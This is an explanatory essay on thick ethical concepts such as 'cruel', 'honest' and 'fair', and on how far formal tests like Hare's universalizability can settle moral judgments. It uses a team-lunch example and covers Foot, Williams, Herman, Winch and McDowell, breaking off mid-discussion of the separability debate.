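# Thick ethical concepts and formal criteria in moral judgment

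## What are thick ethical concepts, and what is in dispute?

Thick ethical concepts are those people use to evaluate an action or a person while also describing it in some detail. Common examples are *cruel*, *honest*, *courageous*, *selfish* and *tactful*. Someone who calls a remark cruel condemns it and also conveys, roughly, that it hurt somebody and that whoever made it either wanted that or did not care. Thin ethical concepts, such as *good*, *wrong*, *permissible* and *ought*, are general evaluative concepts with little or no descriptive content. A listener who hears only that Ann did something wrong yesterday cannot tell whether she stole a bicycle or forgot to visit her mother.

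According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Western moral philosophers have concentrated on thin vocabulary, such as *wrong* and *ought*, for much of their history, at least since Kant. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some have asked whether this was a mistake. If thin words express everything that matters in a moral judgment, then a person might be able to check her judgments by formal criteria, which test a judgment's logical form rather than its subject matter. The best known is R. M. Hare's requirement that she be ready to prescribe the same for every similar case, whoever is affected. If thin words leave out something that matters, passing such a test may not be enough.

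### A team lunch

Suppose a nervous trainee is at a team lunch, and the manager reads out a list of the trainee's mistakes to get a laugh. Every item on the list is true, and the manager does this to every newcomer.

People who agree on everything that happened can still disagree about whether a manager's action was honest, fair or cruel. One colleague may say it was at least honest, since she made nothing up. Another may find it fair because she singled nobody out. A third may think it was cruel and that neither of the other points makes it less so. Someone with no patience for any of these words might say only that it was wrong. A good part of the dispute over thick concepts is about whether that last person has left anything out, and if so, what.

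### Description, evaluation and the is-ought gap

A term is a word. A concept is what the word expresses, and speakers of different languages can share the same concept. A thick term is one that expresses a thick concept. The difference between term and concept matters because the condemnation that goes with "cruel" might be part of the concept, or it might come only from how people use the word.

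"Descriptive" and "evaluative" are harder to define, although it is easy to give examples: *square*, *water* and *unequal in income* are descriptive, while *good*, *bad* and *ought* are evaluative. Saying that descriptive words state facts and evaluative words do something else would assume non-cognitivism, the theory that evaluative language primarily expresses attitudes or prescriptions and does not state facts. For a non-cognitivist, the colleague who says that the manager acted wrongly is doing something closer to booing, or to telling people not to behave like that. Cognitivists hold that she has said something true or false. A definition of thick concepts that both camps can use must not assume either view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy settles for Frank Jackson's 1998 suggestion, which is to make a big list of the terms that people would generally put on the "is" side of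 the line between *is* and *ought*, and count the rest as evaluative.

The is-ought gap is the claim, usually credited to David Hume, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows logically from premises that only describe what is. The list, the nerves and the laughter do not entail that the manager ought to have kept the list in her pocket unless someone adds an evaluation.

In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that thick terms can take us from description to evaluation. Her example was "rude". She argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. But calling it rude condemns it, so an evaluation seems to follow from a plain description because of the meanings of the words alone.

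The same argument is less convincing with "lewd": an act is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a way. Plenty of people accept the premise and reject the conclusion without contradicting themselves. Matti Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, thinks cases like this defeat Foot's argument, although he also thinks any good theory must explain why it looked so attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument's failure as less certain. Refusing to call an act "lewd" does not show that it was not lewd. To use Foot's own comparison, disliking the word "prune" does not make it false that a dried plum is a prune.

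*Lewd* and *chaste* are the standard examples of objectionable thick concepts. A thick concept is objectionable to a person who rejects the evaluation built into it or customarily attached to it. Someone who calls Isolde chaste is normally praising her sexual restraint, so a person who sees no special merit in such restraint will tend to avoid the word or put it in scare quotes. People with different values object to different concepts. Atheists are likely to balk at *blasphemous*, and a believer in unbridled markets may balk at *selfish*. Eklund uses "objectionable" in a stronger sense, for concepts that presuppose false evaluative claims. In that sense, people can be wrong about which concepts are objectionable, and their discomfort with a word doesn't establish that its concept is.

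### From thick description to thick concepts

The label came into ethics by way of anthropology. In the late 1960s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle wrote of "thick" descriptions, which include people's intentions and purposes as well as their bodily movements. A thin description of the lunch would be that a woman looked at a sheet of paper and produced sounds, while a thicker one would be that she read out a list to get a laugh. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz adopted the phrase in 1973 and emphasized what such details mean in a particular culture. In this office, for example, the reading might be how newcomers join the team. Neither Ryle nor Geertz required a thick description to contain an evaluation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* makes clear, and the description of the lunch so far contains none.

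Bernard Williams gave the word "thick" its present use in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples include *treachery*, *promise*, *brutality*, *courage*, *coward*, *lie* and *gratitude*, which seem, in his phrase, "to express a union of fact and value". He contributed the name more than the idea, since Hare had already distinguished two kinds of evaluative word in 1952. Williams kept the connection to a culture that the word had in Geertz's work. For example, *chaste* is useful only where people hold a certain kind of sexual morality.

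Williams characterized thick concepts as both world-guided and action-guiding. They are world-guided because one can apply them rightly or wrongly, and people who have acquired such a concept can largely agree on whether it fits a new situation, even if some disagreements at the margin never end. They are action-guiding because, if the concept applies, that often gives someone a reason to do or avoid something, though other reasons may outweigh it. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection* uses the example of *infidelity*. The charge is a criticism, but the accuser has to withdraw it if it turns out that the accused never went back on any agreement. Similarly, in the lunch example, the colleague who spoke of cruelty will probably take it back if it comes out that the trainee wrote the list and begged the manager to read it.

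Thin concepts, on this account, guide action only. Williams says of *right* and other very general ethical concepts that they "do not display world-guidedness".

A moral realist, who thinks that there are moral facts for judgments to get right, will not accept that, because she thinks that whether *good* or *wrong* applies also depends on what the world is like. The colleague who merely called the reading wrong will probably take it back too, once she learns who wrote the list. Eklund presses this objection and considers the obvious reply that thick concepts depend on what the world is like in *descriptive* respects. This does not help much, because on many theories thin concepts stand for properties that one could also pick out in purely descriptive words. A utilitarian might hold, for example, that an act's wrongness just is its producing less happiness than some alternative. Eklund concludes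 that the contrast concerns concepts rather than properties, and that thick concepts stand in some special relation to descriptive *concepts*, whatever the properties turn out to be.

T. M. Scanlon (2003) raises a different worry in *Thickness and Theory*, arguing that world-guidedness cannot by itself make judgments of cruelty objective. Williams also holds that nobody can follow how a community applies a thick concept without grasping, at least in imagination, its evaluative point, the concern that explains why people have the concept. If so, the evaluative outlook partly guides how people apply the concept, and one would first have to show that this outlook is objective. Scanlon suggests that a concept's thickness lies in the richness of the outlook behind it. On this view, *betrayal* and *honor* belong to particular social worlds, while *right* and *duty* are comparatively empty, and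 the differences in their empirical content follow from this.

Given these disagreements, a modest definition is the safest. A thick concept is one whose use involves both evaluation and substantial non-evaluative description. This leaves open whether the evaluation is part of a word's meaning or only regularly accompanies its use. Taken literally, however, the definition also includes phrases such as "good with children", which combine praise with description but which hardly anyone has in mind when speaking of thick concepts. Eklund suspects that a fully general account may not exist, because the class is too mixed.

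### Where *honest*, *fair* and *cruel* belong

*Cruel* is as standard an example as there is. The other two words are less comfortable.

In his 1987 review of Williams's book, Samuel Scheffler pointed to several concepts that are hard to classify as thick or thin, such as *just*, *fair*, *impartial*, *rights*, *autonomy*, *well-being* and *consent*. They have more descriptive content than *good* but less than *cruel*. Scheffler thought the two-way division was a considerable oversimplification and suggested that the difference is one of degree. Many philosophers have followed him and speak of a continuum, with *good* and *bad* at one end, *kind* and *cruel* at the other, and *fair* somewhere between.

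In 1995, Williams conceded that some concepts "lie between the thick and the thin", and gave *justice* as an example. Being just is one reason why an action can be right, so *just* has more content than *right*. But people can hold rival conceptions of justice, so its content is less settled than that of a thick concept. In *Justice, thick versus thin*, Brent Kyle finds neither argument convincing. He replies that being right is likewise only one reason why an action can be good, yet nobody infers that *right* is too thick to be thin. People may also hold rival theories of courage, which is a thick concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that thick and thin concepts could differ in kind even if other concepts lie between them. Belief and disbelief, for example, are different kinds of state, although both come in degrees and suspended judgment lies between them.

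The lunch example shows why *fair* is hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality describes impartiality in its broadest sense as a formal notion, and moral impartiality as a substantive and disputed one. The manager treats every newcomer alike, so she is impartial among them in the formal sense. Whether she is fair depends on what else one thinks fairness demands. It may matter whether she reads out her own mistakes, or those of people who have been there ten years, and whether the same joke hurts a nervous trainee more than a confident one. Two people can disagree about this even though both know what "fair" means. *Cruel* seems to leave less room for such disagreement, though it leaves some.

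*Honest* raises the opposite doubt, whether it is evaluative enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson allowed that it may be vague whether *honest* is partly evaluative or purely descriptive. The lunch example shows why someone might have this doubt. If honesty is a matter of saying only what one believes to be true, then the manager was honest, but calling her honest may not praise her, as the phrase "brutally honest" suggests. If honesty also requires giving a true impression of the whole, a list of somebody's mistakes that leaves out the successes may fall short of it, and it takes judgment to say how far.

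### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that moral judgment requires thick concepts can mean at least three things, and people can easily argue for one and think they have shown another.

- The noticing claim: people need thick concepts to notice and describe what there is to judge.
- The content claim: with thick concepts people say something that they could not say with thin concepts plus description.
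- The learning claim: nobody could learn to judge morally without thick concepts.

The noticing claim concerns what happens before any verdict. The manager may sincerely think of the reading as a bit of fun. If asked whether anyone in her position may have a bit of fun with any newcomer, even if she were the newcomer, she may consistently say yes. If she made a mistake, she made it earlier, when she settled on that description. A person who has the concept of cruelty watches for certain things, such as who at the table is not laughing. But a thick concept may not be the only kind that would have helped. *Painful* is plausibly a descriptive concept, and somebody who paid close attention to other people's pain might have noticed the trainee without having any idea of cruelty.

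Suppose everybody has noticed everything about the lunch. One colleague describes it completely in non-evaluative words and adds that it was wrong, while another says it was cruel. According to the content claim, the second colleague has said something the first has not, however detailed the first description is. Philosophers who think *cruel* divides into a description and a thin evaluation deny this.

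The learning claim is about how people learn to make moral judgments, and it is at least partly a matter for psychologists. Adults tell children that something was mean, or not fair, and perhaps no one learns morality except through lessons like these. Philosophers discuss a related question, whether thick concepts are prior to thin ones in the order of explanation, so that no one could understand *wrong* without some concepts like *cruel*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view thick centralism and notes that explicit statements of it are rare. If it were true, it would support the learning claim. The learning claim would not in turn support thick centralism, since children might need thick concepts for psychological reasons even if the meaning of *wrong* does not depend on them.

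One can accept some of these claims and deny others. A philosopher may hold that *cruel* amounts to a description plus *bad*, and still think that children need the word, much as they may need their fingers to learn to add. Another may hold that *cruel* is irreplaceable, and still allow that a person who had never met the concept could make a moral judgment that the lunch was wrong, though a poorer one than her colleague's.

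Someone could accept all of the claims and still not know which thick concepts to use. Scanlon remarks that content is a virtue only if it is the right content, and that there are many thick concepts one would not want to use. A colleague who relied on concepts such as *soft* and *thin-skinned* would also have noticed the trainee's nerves, but might have criticized the trainee.

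## How far can formal criteria alone take a moral judgment?

Immanuel Kant set out the best-known formal test of a moral judgment in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A person first states her maxim, the principle she is about to act on, which specifies what she will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. She then imagines everyone acting on it, as if it were a law of nature, and asks whether she can will that. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he could not get his loan. A maxim of never helping anyone fails the test for a different reason. A world without help is possible, but Kant thinks no rational being could will it, because it would deprive her of help she will sometimes need.

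The Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) turned this idea into a theory of what moral words mean. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) borrowed Kant's question "with a small though important modification". To ask whether I ought to do something in certain circumstances, he wrote, is to ask whether I will that doing it in such circumstances should become a universal law. The modification is presumably that Hare asks what a person does will, whereas Kant asked what one *can* will. Kant was thinking of the will of any rational being, but Hare's question is for a particular person, whose answer may depend on her own likes and dislikes.

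### The debtor

Hare's theory is called universal prescriptivism because it gives moral judgments two formal features. They are prescriptive and they are universalizable.

A statement is prescriptive, in Hare's sense, if it entails at least one imperative, with the help of factual statements if necessary. "The manager ought to put the list away" entails "Let the manager put the list away", so she cannot sincerely accept the first and reject the second. An obvious objection is that people often do this. The manager might say "I know I shouldn't" and start reading the list anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare first replied that such a person may be psychologically unable to do what she says she ought to, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense. He later acknowledged that different things go wrong in different cases.

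Universalizability means that anyone who judges one case must make the same judgment about every case with the same universal features, regardless of who occupies which role. A universal principle mentions no individuals, but it may be very specific. "Always give true evidence on oath" is more specific than "Always tell the truth", but both are universal. So Hare can consider as many details of the team lunch as he likes, provided he would judge any other lunch with those details the same way. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he insisted that breaking this requirement is a logical error rather than a moral one, and that no substantive moral principle follows from the requirement alone.

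His main example in that book adapts a parable from the Gospel of Matthew. A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. B would like to do this to A, and wonders whether he can say that he *ought* to. If he says so, he must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who does not pay. C is in exactly that position towards B, so B must accept that C ought to imprison him. Since "ought" is prescriptive, B must then also accept "Let C put me into prison". He is not ready to accept this, so he has to give up the judgment that he ought to imprison A.

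B can imagine a case in which he is the debtor, and his judgment about A commits him to a prescription for that case too, so the argument does not require C to exist. Nor does it depend on B being afraid of C, since it would be just as good if C never heard what B did to A.

Hare says the argument needs facts, logic, inclinations and imagination. B must know what happens to people in prison. He must be willing to use "ought" with its two logical features. He must dislike the prospect of prison, since somebody who did not mind what happened to himself or to anyone else would have no reason to reject any principle. And he must imagine being in A's place vividly enough to arouse that dislike. Imagination without the readiness to universalize can make things worse, because a vindictive person may picture his victim's suffering to enjoy it more.

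Hare claims that B, because he dislikes prison, cannot sincerely assent to a principle that would put him there. He does not claim to deduce from this dislike that imprisoning debtors is wrong, since he thought no step from *is* to *ought* was valid. B can still avoid the argument by saying only "I *will* put A into prison", without using "ought". Hare would then have no objection to make, at least on grounds of consistency.

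The manager can go through the same steps. Suppose she thinks she ought to read out the list because that is how newcomers join the team. She must accept that if she were the newcomer, somebody ought to read out her mistakes. She has to imagine being the newcomer with the trainee's nerves, not with her own confidence and fifteen years in the job. If she cannot honestly prescribe the reading for that case, she cannot say she ought to read out the list now.

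### The fanatic

But perhaps she can. She may believe that people, especially nervous ones, must learn to take a joke, and she may sincerely want someone to do the same to her if she were nervous and new.

Hare calls people like this fanatics. A fanatic holds an ideal so firmly that he will accept its consequences even against his own interests. Hare's extreme example is a Nazi who is sincerely prepared to be sent to a gas chamber if he turns out to be a Jew. Such a desire is eccentric, but Hare thought logic cannot prevent anyone from having it. In 1963 he was content to accept this limit. He argued that hardly anyone who understood the consequences would accept them, and that persecution happens because the few real fanatics have many allies who have never thought the matter through. Many of these allies rely on false beliefs, such as that their victims do not much mind, which can be refuted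 in the ordinary way.

Hare's reassurance that few people would sincerely prescribe cruel treatment for themselves is plausible for gas chambers but much less plausible for hazing. Plenty of people went through a rough welcome when they were young, believe it did them good, and would sincerely wish it on themselves again. They are not monsters, and they may have thought about it carefully. The less terrible the treatment, the easier it is to prescribe for oneself, so the reassurance is weakest for the small cruelties that most people commit.

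### From universalizing to adding up

*Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992) describes how Hare, who believed from the start that there is a rational way to reach substantive moral judgments, came to claim that rational agents must settle moral disputes as utilitarians do. Hare sets out the full version of this claim in his third major book, *Moral Thinking* (1981).

1. Whoever says that the manager ought to read out the list prescribes this for every possible case with the same universal features. In some of these cases the speaker is the manager, in some she is a colleague, and in some she is the trainee.
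2. To suppose that one is the trainee is to give the trainee's preferences weight as if they were one's own. Hare took this to be part of the meaning of "I", which he thought partly prescriptive.
3. The speaker must therefore take on the preferences of everyone affected, each at its full strength, and cannot favour a role because she happens to occupy it.
4. What she can rationally prescribe is whatever satisfies all these preferences best on balance.

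The result is preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that most satisfies people's preferences, weighted by strength. It also deals with the fanatic, because his ideal now counts as one more preference. If it is weaker than the combined preferences of the people who would suffer for it, insisting on it means favouring his own preferences over theirs because they are his, which Hare regarded as a kind of egoism.

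The lunch example, with invented numbers, shows how this calculation works without the word "cruel". Suppose the trainee's preference against the reading has a strength of 8, the manager's preference for it a strength of 3, and each colleague's preference for it a strength of 1. With four colleagues at the table, the preferences in favour add up to 3 + 4 = 7, which is less than 8, so the reading is wrong. With five, the two sides tie. With ten, the preferences in favour add up to 3 + 10 = 13, so the reading is permitted, and if the manager's only alternative is to keep the list in her pocket, she *ought* to read it out.

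A utilitarian will reply that real lunches are not like this. Some colleagues squirm, and the trainee may dread coming to work for a month, in which case 8 may be too low a figure for the harm. Most importantly, the manager has other ways to get a laugh. If a list of her own mistakes would amuse ten people nearly as much and hurt nobody, the original reading is wrong however many people are at the table. These are good replies, and they probably answer most cases in which the sum looks shocking, but they don't apply when the numbers are right and there is no better joke.

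A critic objects to counting the laughter in the manager's favour at all in that case. If she thinks the reading cruel, she is unlikely to treat each additional amused colleague as a point for the manager, and she may well think that ten people laughing at a frightened person is worse than four. Hare would answer that she is giving a preference less weight because she disapproves of its content, and that this is what the fanatic does. On his view, her disapproval may enter the calculation only in proportion to its strength, like anybody else's. They disagree about whether one may evaluate the laughter before adding up the preferences or only afterwards.

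The encyclopedia article *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* reports that Hare based his utilitarianism on conceptual analysis and not on moral intuition, since he thought relying on intuitions led to relativism. If he was right, anyone who uses moral concepts consistently, with full awareness of the facts, must end up a utilitarian. But the second step of his argument, which moves from imagining that I am someone else to endorsing that person's wishes, is hard to accept as a matter of meaning alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Napoleon, who very much wanted to win at Waterloo. If supposing that I am Napoleon meant endorsing his wishes completely, I could never prescribe that men like Napoleon be defeated. Hare needs a weaker kind of identification, in which I give some weight to Napoleon's wishes and also to everyone else's. This idea is attractive, but it is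 not obvious that a person who rejects it has misunderstood the word "I".

Moral judgment also depends on which preferences count. Suppose an eleventh colleague is on holiday and will never hear about the lunch, but likes the thought of newcomers being humbled. Hare was inclined to count all preferences, including those about things that never affect the person who has them, although he described the question as unfinished business. Another philosopher might count only people's preferences about their own experiences. The two could both universalize correctly and still reach opposite verdicts on the same lunch, so here, at least, the verdict depends on something besides logical form.

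### Firm principles for everyday use

Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking, an idea that *Richard Hare*, a short profile of him, traces back to a section of *Freedom and Reason*. At the critical level, people reason as described above. Hare wanted people to make everyday decisions at the intuitive level, where they follow fairly simple principles absorbed so well that breaking one feels bad. He called the two levels "archangels" and "proles", but he meant roles that each person learns to alternate between, not classes of people.

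Critical thinking selects the principles for the intuitive level according to how much good comes of people's accepting them, which may differ from how much good would come of their following them perfectly. A principle that forbids adultery except when the marriage is breaking up anyway might do more good than a flat prohibition if everyone applied it correctly. But people tempted to commit adultery easily persuade themselves that a marriage is breaking up, so the flat prohibition may be the better one to teach.

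The same reasoning applies to the lunch. "Don't humiliate newcomers unless enough people would enjoy it" is a terrible principle to give to a manager who is looking forward to her joke, because she will overestimate the laughter and underestimate how much the trainee will be hurt. A manager whose upbringing makes her recoil from humiliating people will do better over a career, even if she misses an occasion on which thirteen would really have outweighed eight. Hare can therefore agree with nearly everyone that the manager should leave the list in her pocket, and he can state the principle as "Don't be cruel".

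Long before he distinguished two levels of moral thinking, Hare compared moral education with learning to drive. A learner is told always to signal before stopping. When a child leaps in front of the car, she keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling, and afterwards she accepts the rule with an exception for emergencies. Hare calls this a decision of principle, since the exception holds for every similar emergency. Most of the time a good driver acts from habit and could not state her rules. But she keeps checking her habits, because she can be sure that they are not perfect.

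Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie both doubted that one person can think at both levels. Suppose the manager recoils from the reading as cruel, but also believes, as a critical thinker, that satisfying preferences is all that matters in the end and that her recoil is useful for bringing this about. Williams argued that such moral responses are a way of seeing the situation, and that one cannot see it that way while regarding them merely as a means. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the general aim of victory and the principles of war all at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this convincing for rules of thumb, which a person drops as soon as they stop serving her purpose. But Hare wanted principles with a stronger hold than that. If the manager sets aside her aversion to cruelty whenever her calculations favour a cruel act, the aversion won't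 protect her when she miscalculates.

This suggests that even if critical thinking can be done without the word "cruel", people whose principles are chosen that way cannot easily treat the word as a mere convenience. Preference utilitarianism could still be true, since a true theory can be awkward to live with.

### What Hare made of words like "cruel"

In 1952, Hare distinguished "primarily" evaluative words from "secondarily" evaluative ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his examples of the first kind are standard thin terms and some of his examples of the second are standard thick ones. By 1997, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare was equating his distinction with the one between thin and thick terms.

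Both kinds of word have descriptive and prescriptive meaning, but the prescriptive meaning is more firmly attached to "good" and the descriptive meaning to "industrious". Suppose the members of a society come to despise hard work. They will still use "good" to commend people, but will now apply it to the idle. They will still call people who work hard "industrious", but no longer as praise. In *Prescriptivism*, Hare (1998) made the corresponding point about moral statements in general, that their descriptive element varies between persons and cultures while the prescriptive element remains constant.

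On this account, "cruel" is secondarily evaluative. Calling the manager cruel describes roughly what she did and normally condemns her for it, but speakers could drop the condemnation and keep the description. Hare also used this possibility in his reply to Philippa Foot. Usually no neutral word exists, so a speaker who wants only to describe has to rely on tone of voice. Hare did not think the lack of a neutral word mattered much, since one could exist.

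Hare does think that words like "cruel" are risky in an argument. He presents reasoning about what to do as having a major premise, which states a principle, and a minor premise, which states the facts. He advises the inexperienced to keep value-words out of the minor premise, where an evaluation can go unexamined. He realizes that avoiding every word that could be evaluative would be close to impossible, so he asks only that the words in the factual premise have definite tests that do not involve evaluation. "The reading was cruel" can therefore serve as a factual premise only if "cruel" just means, for example, that the manager hurt somebody and either wanted to or did not care. The principle that one ought not to do such things has to be stated separately, so that everyone can see it and try to universalize it.

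This is a sensible precaution against a manager who calls the trainee "thin-skinned" and thinks she has stated a fact. But Hare's method assumes that thick words such as "cruel" have a definite test that is free of evaluation. If cruelty has no such test, people who follow his advice will no longer be talking about cruelty.

### Which features matter?

A manager who thinks of the reading as a bit of fun, or as a team tradition, can prescribe it for everybody without hesitation, so whether she passes the test may depend on how she describes it. Elizabeth Anscombe made this objection to Kant in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), calling his rule about universalizable maxims useless without some stipulation of what counts as a relevant description of an action.

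Hare's test handles this problem better than Kant's, which lets a person choose a flattering maxim. Hare asks the person to consider an exactly similar case with the roles reversed, and two exactly similar cases fall under all the same descriptions. Calling her act a tradition doesn't help the manager, because the act is also a tradition in the reversed case, where she is the one who turns red.

The same move works against people who add details to suit themselves. Hare imagines arguing with a man who thinks black skin is a sufficient reason for discriminating against somebody. He tells the man that scientists have bred a highly infectious bacillus that turns white skin permanently black, and black skin white. If the man believes the story, he must accept either that his black neighbours will acquire the right to oppress him once he has caught the disease, or that skin colour is not a sufficient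 reason. He can treat a feature as morally relevant only if he also lets it count when other people have it.

Hare preferred this to drawing up a list of relevant features from what people already believe. He suspected that an investigator would find one list in ancient Sparta and another in South Africa, then under apartheid. A list also wouldn't explain why any feature was on it. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes that a community's thick concepts can settle what is relevant.

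People cannot imagine a case that is exactly similar in every detail, only one with the details they have noticed. If the manager has not noticed that the trainee is nervous, she will imagine a pleasant lunch when she reverses the roles, and will readily prescribe it. Hare would say that she lacks the facts, one of his ingredients, and she does. But there are endlessly many facts about a lunch, so she needs some idea of which to look for. Hare himself wrote in 1952 that moral principles serve to identify which effects of an action are more relevant than others, and that someone who remembers the principles she has acted on can learn to pick out the relevant aspects of a situation quickly. An archangel who knows everything can do without this help, but the rest of us come to the test with principles already in place, and what we put into it depends on them.

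Barbara Herman, a Kantian, reached a similar view of Kant's test in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985). She argues that agents could not use the test without prior moral knowledge. They need "rules of moral salience", which they acquire in their upbringing and which make certain features of a situation stand out as calling for moral attention. A person with such rules notices that what she is about to say is false, or that it will hurt somebody, and realizes that she needs a justification. The rules help her recognize when to test her maxim and what to include in it, but not what her duty is. Because the rules express an understanding of what it is to respect persons as ends in themselves, Herman treats them as more than local custom, and people can criticize and correct a set of rules that overlooks someone.

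Herman saves Kant's test by giving up the idea that form is enough. The manager includes the trainee's nerves in her maxim because somebody taught her to care about such things, and the test has nothing to reject until she does. Hare can say nearly the same about intuitive principles, except that for him critical thinking decides which of them are worth teaching. But human beings also have to do the critical thinking, and they will notice most readily what their upbringing taught them to notice. This need not be a vicious circle, any more than checking one thermometer against another is, but it does mean that formal criteria never work by themselves.

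This only partly supports the claim about noticing, because a rule of salience may use a descriptive concept such as *painful* instead of a thick one. A defender of the claim would still have to argue that any list of such rules would miss some cases that a person with the concept of cruelty would catch.

### Must everyone in the same position reach the same verdict?

Peter Winch attacked universalizability itself in *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965), which discusses Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*. Billy is a well-liked young sailor on a British warship in 1797, shortly after serious mutinies in the fleet. The master-at-arms, Claggart, falsely accuses him of plotting another. Billy's stammer stops him from answering, so he strikes Claggart, who dies. Captain Vere believes that Billy is innocent before God, but also that naval law and the safety of the ship require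 his death, and Billy is hanged.

Winch puts himself in Vere's place, considers everything that Vere considered, and concludes that he could not have condemned Billy, and that it would have been wrong for him to do so. But he does not conclude that Vere acted wrongly. Both of them feel the full force of the two moral demands. Part of what each learns in deciding is about himself and what is morally possible for him, and Winch sees no reason why this should bind another captain. He limits this claim to judgments that a person makes about his own action when serious moral demands conflict.

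A defender of Hare can appeal to the distinction between universal and general. Vere and Winch have different characters, and a character is a universal feature, since somebody else could have one just like it. So Winch can hold that anyone with a character like his ought to spare Billy and that anyone with a character like Vere's ought not to. This preserves universalizability. But if the only difference between the two men is that Winch finds he cannot condemn Billy and Vere finds he must, the principle amounts to "Do what you find you must do after serious thought". That principle is universal, but nobody could use it to reach a decision, because it applies only once they have decided.

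It seems better to reply that Vere was permitted either to condemn Billy or to spare him. This judgment universalizes, since it can be applied to anyone in Vere's position, and it explains why Winch does not blame him. Winch's feeling that he himself could not have condemned Billy then expresses a personal ideal, which he need not demand of others. Winch would presumably object that this makes his verdict sound too optional, because he did not regard sparing Billy as a mere preference. But people often feel bound by things they would not require of anyone else, such as a vow or an exceptionally high standard of honesty. A formalist can accept that Winch felt bound in this way without accepting that condemning Billy would have been wrong in the sense that applies to everyone.

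Even if Winch is right about Vere, his argument applies only when there is a serious moral demand on each side, and the manager has only a joke on her side. She could not excuse herself to the trainee by saying that she had searched her conscience and found that the reading was right for her.

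## Can a word such as "cruel" be split into a description and a verdict?

R. M. Hare thought that "cruel" could be split this way, since speakers could keep the description and drop the condemnation. His account is a version of separability, the view that a thick concept consists of a descriptive part and an evaluative part that one can in principle tell apart. The denial of this view is called inseparability. If Hare is right, a colleague who fully describes the lunch and condemns the manager for what she did would add nothing by calling it "cruel".

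### Rude, lewd and dried plums

Philippa Foot's argument about the word "rude" was part of an attack on Hare's view of moral disagreement, in which every moral argument ultimately rests on a principle that one person asserts and another may deny. Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, pointed out that nobody describes other kinds of argument this way. For example, a man who has heard all the evidence about the shape of the earth can't just ask why he should believe that it is round.

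Foot chose "rude" because it condemns, if only mildly, and because its conditions of use are fairly clear. She held that behaviour is rude if it causes offence by indicating lack of respect. Suppose a man denies this and says that the really rude thing is to walk slowly up to a front door, though he does not believe that doing so offends anyone. Foot argued that he is only using the word, without thinking slow walking rude, like someone who claims to be sitting on a pile of hay and mentions its four wooden legs as evidence. He could scold children for walking slowly, but he could never apologize for his own "rudeness", because he would have to admit that it had caused no offence. For this reason Foot held that nobody can consistently accept that behaviour causes offence in this way and deny that it is rude.

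According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare replied in 1963 that arguments of the same form fail with ethnic slurs. For example, one could argue that Hans is German, so he is a "Kraut", so he is in one way bad. If each step followed from the last, nobody could accept that Hans is German without thinking the worse of him. People can, so one of the steps must fail, and Hare thought that the argument about rudeness fails in the same way.

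Slurs may be a special case, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* compares two sentences. Someone who says "Pam believes that the show is lewd" may still think the show harmless, whereas someone who says "Pam believes that Hans is a Kraut" sounds prejudiced too. The reply is therefore stronger when it uses "lewd", which is a thick term like "rude". A person who sees nothing bad in overt sexual display must accept at most that such an act is lewd in a neutral sense, which she can signal with scare quotes or tone of voice.

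Even this does not quite refute Foot, since an act that someone refuses to call lewd may still be lewd. But Foot herself allowed that a man may admit that some behaviour causes offence and still decline to call it rude, and she said that this is *not* like refusing to say about prunes what one has admitted about dried plums. Arguments with him about what is rude, she wrote, "would not so much break down as never begin", since "rude" belongs to a practice of praising and blaming people for their manners, and he may reject the whole practice.

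With that concession, Foot and Hare can both be right about much of this. Someone who uses "rude" to judge behaviour cannot decide for herself what counts as evidence of rudeness. But admitting that a remark caused offence does not force her to judge it in terms of rudeness, or to condemn it.

Foot thought that moral words in general work the same way. A person can give them up altogether, but anyone who uses them has to accept certain kinds of evidence, such as harm and benefit. Otherwise, she argued, a community could have a basic moral principle against looking at hedgehogs by moonlight, even if its members admitted that the rule was completely pointless. Hare could answer that such a principle is moral in form and that hardly anyone would sincerely prescribe it. That answer will satisfy people who already think that form is what makes a principle moral, but the hedgehog example gives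 everyone else a good reason to doubt this, whether or not "rude" can be split into a description and a verdict.

### The outsider

Most writers who reject separability cite a passage in John McDowell's 1981 essay *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. An account like Hare's, McDowell argued, implies that a competent judge does two separate things. She detects some plain feature of the world, and she takes a certain attitude to whatever has it. But then somebody else should be able to learn to detect the feature without the attitude. Applied to *cruel*, and following the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument runs:

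1. Suppose *cruel* divides into an evaluation and a non-evaluative description that fits all cruel things and nothing else. Then a person could learn to apply "cruel" correctly, even in new cases, without understanding what people have against cruelty.
2. Nobody could learn to do this without understanding what people have against cruelty.
3. So *cruel* does not divide in this way.

The disentangling argument imagines an outsider who does not share the evaluative outlook of the people who use a concept. In a passage that Elstein and Hurka (2009) quote at length in *From Thick to Thin*, McDowell allows that she could predict how a community will use its word for some virtue without admiring what its members admire. But he denies that she could do so without at least trying to make sense of their admiration.

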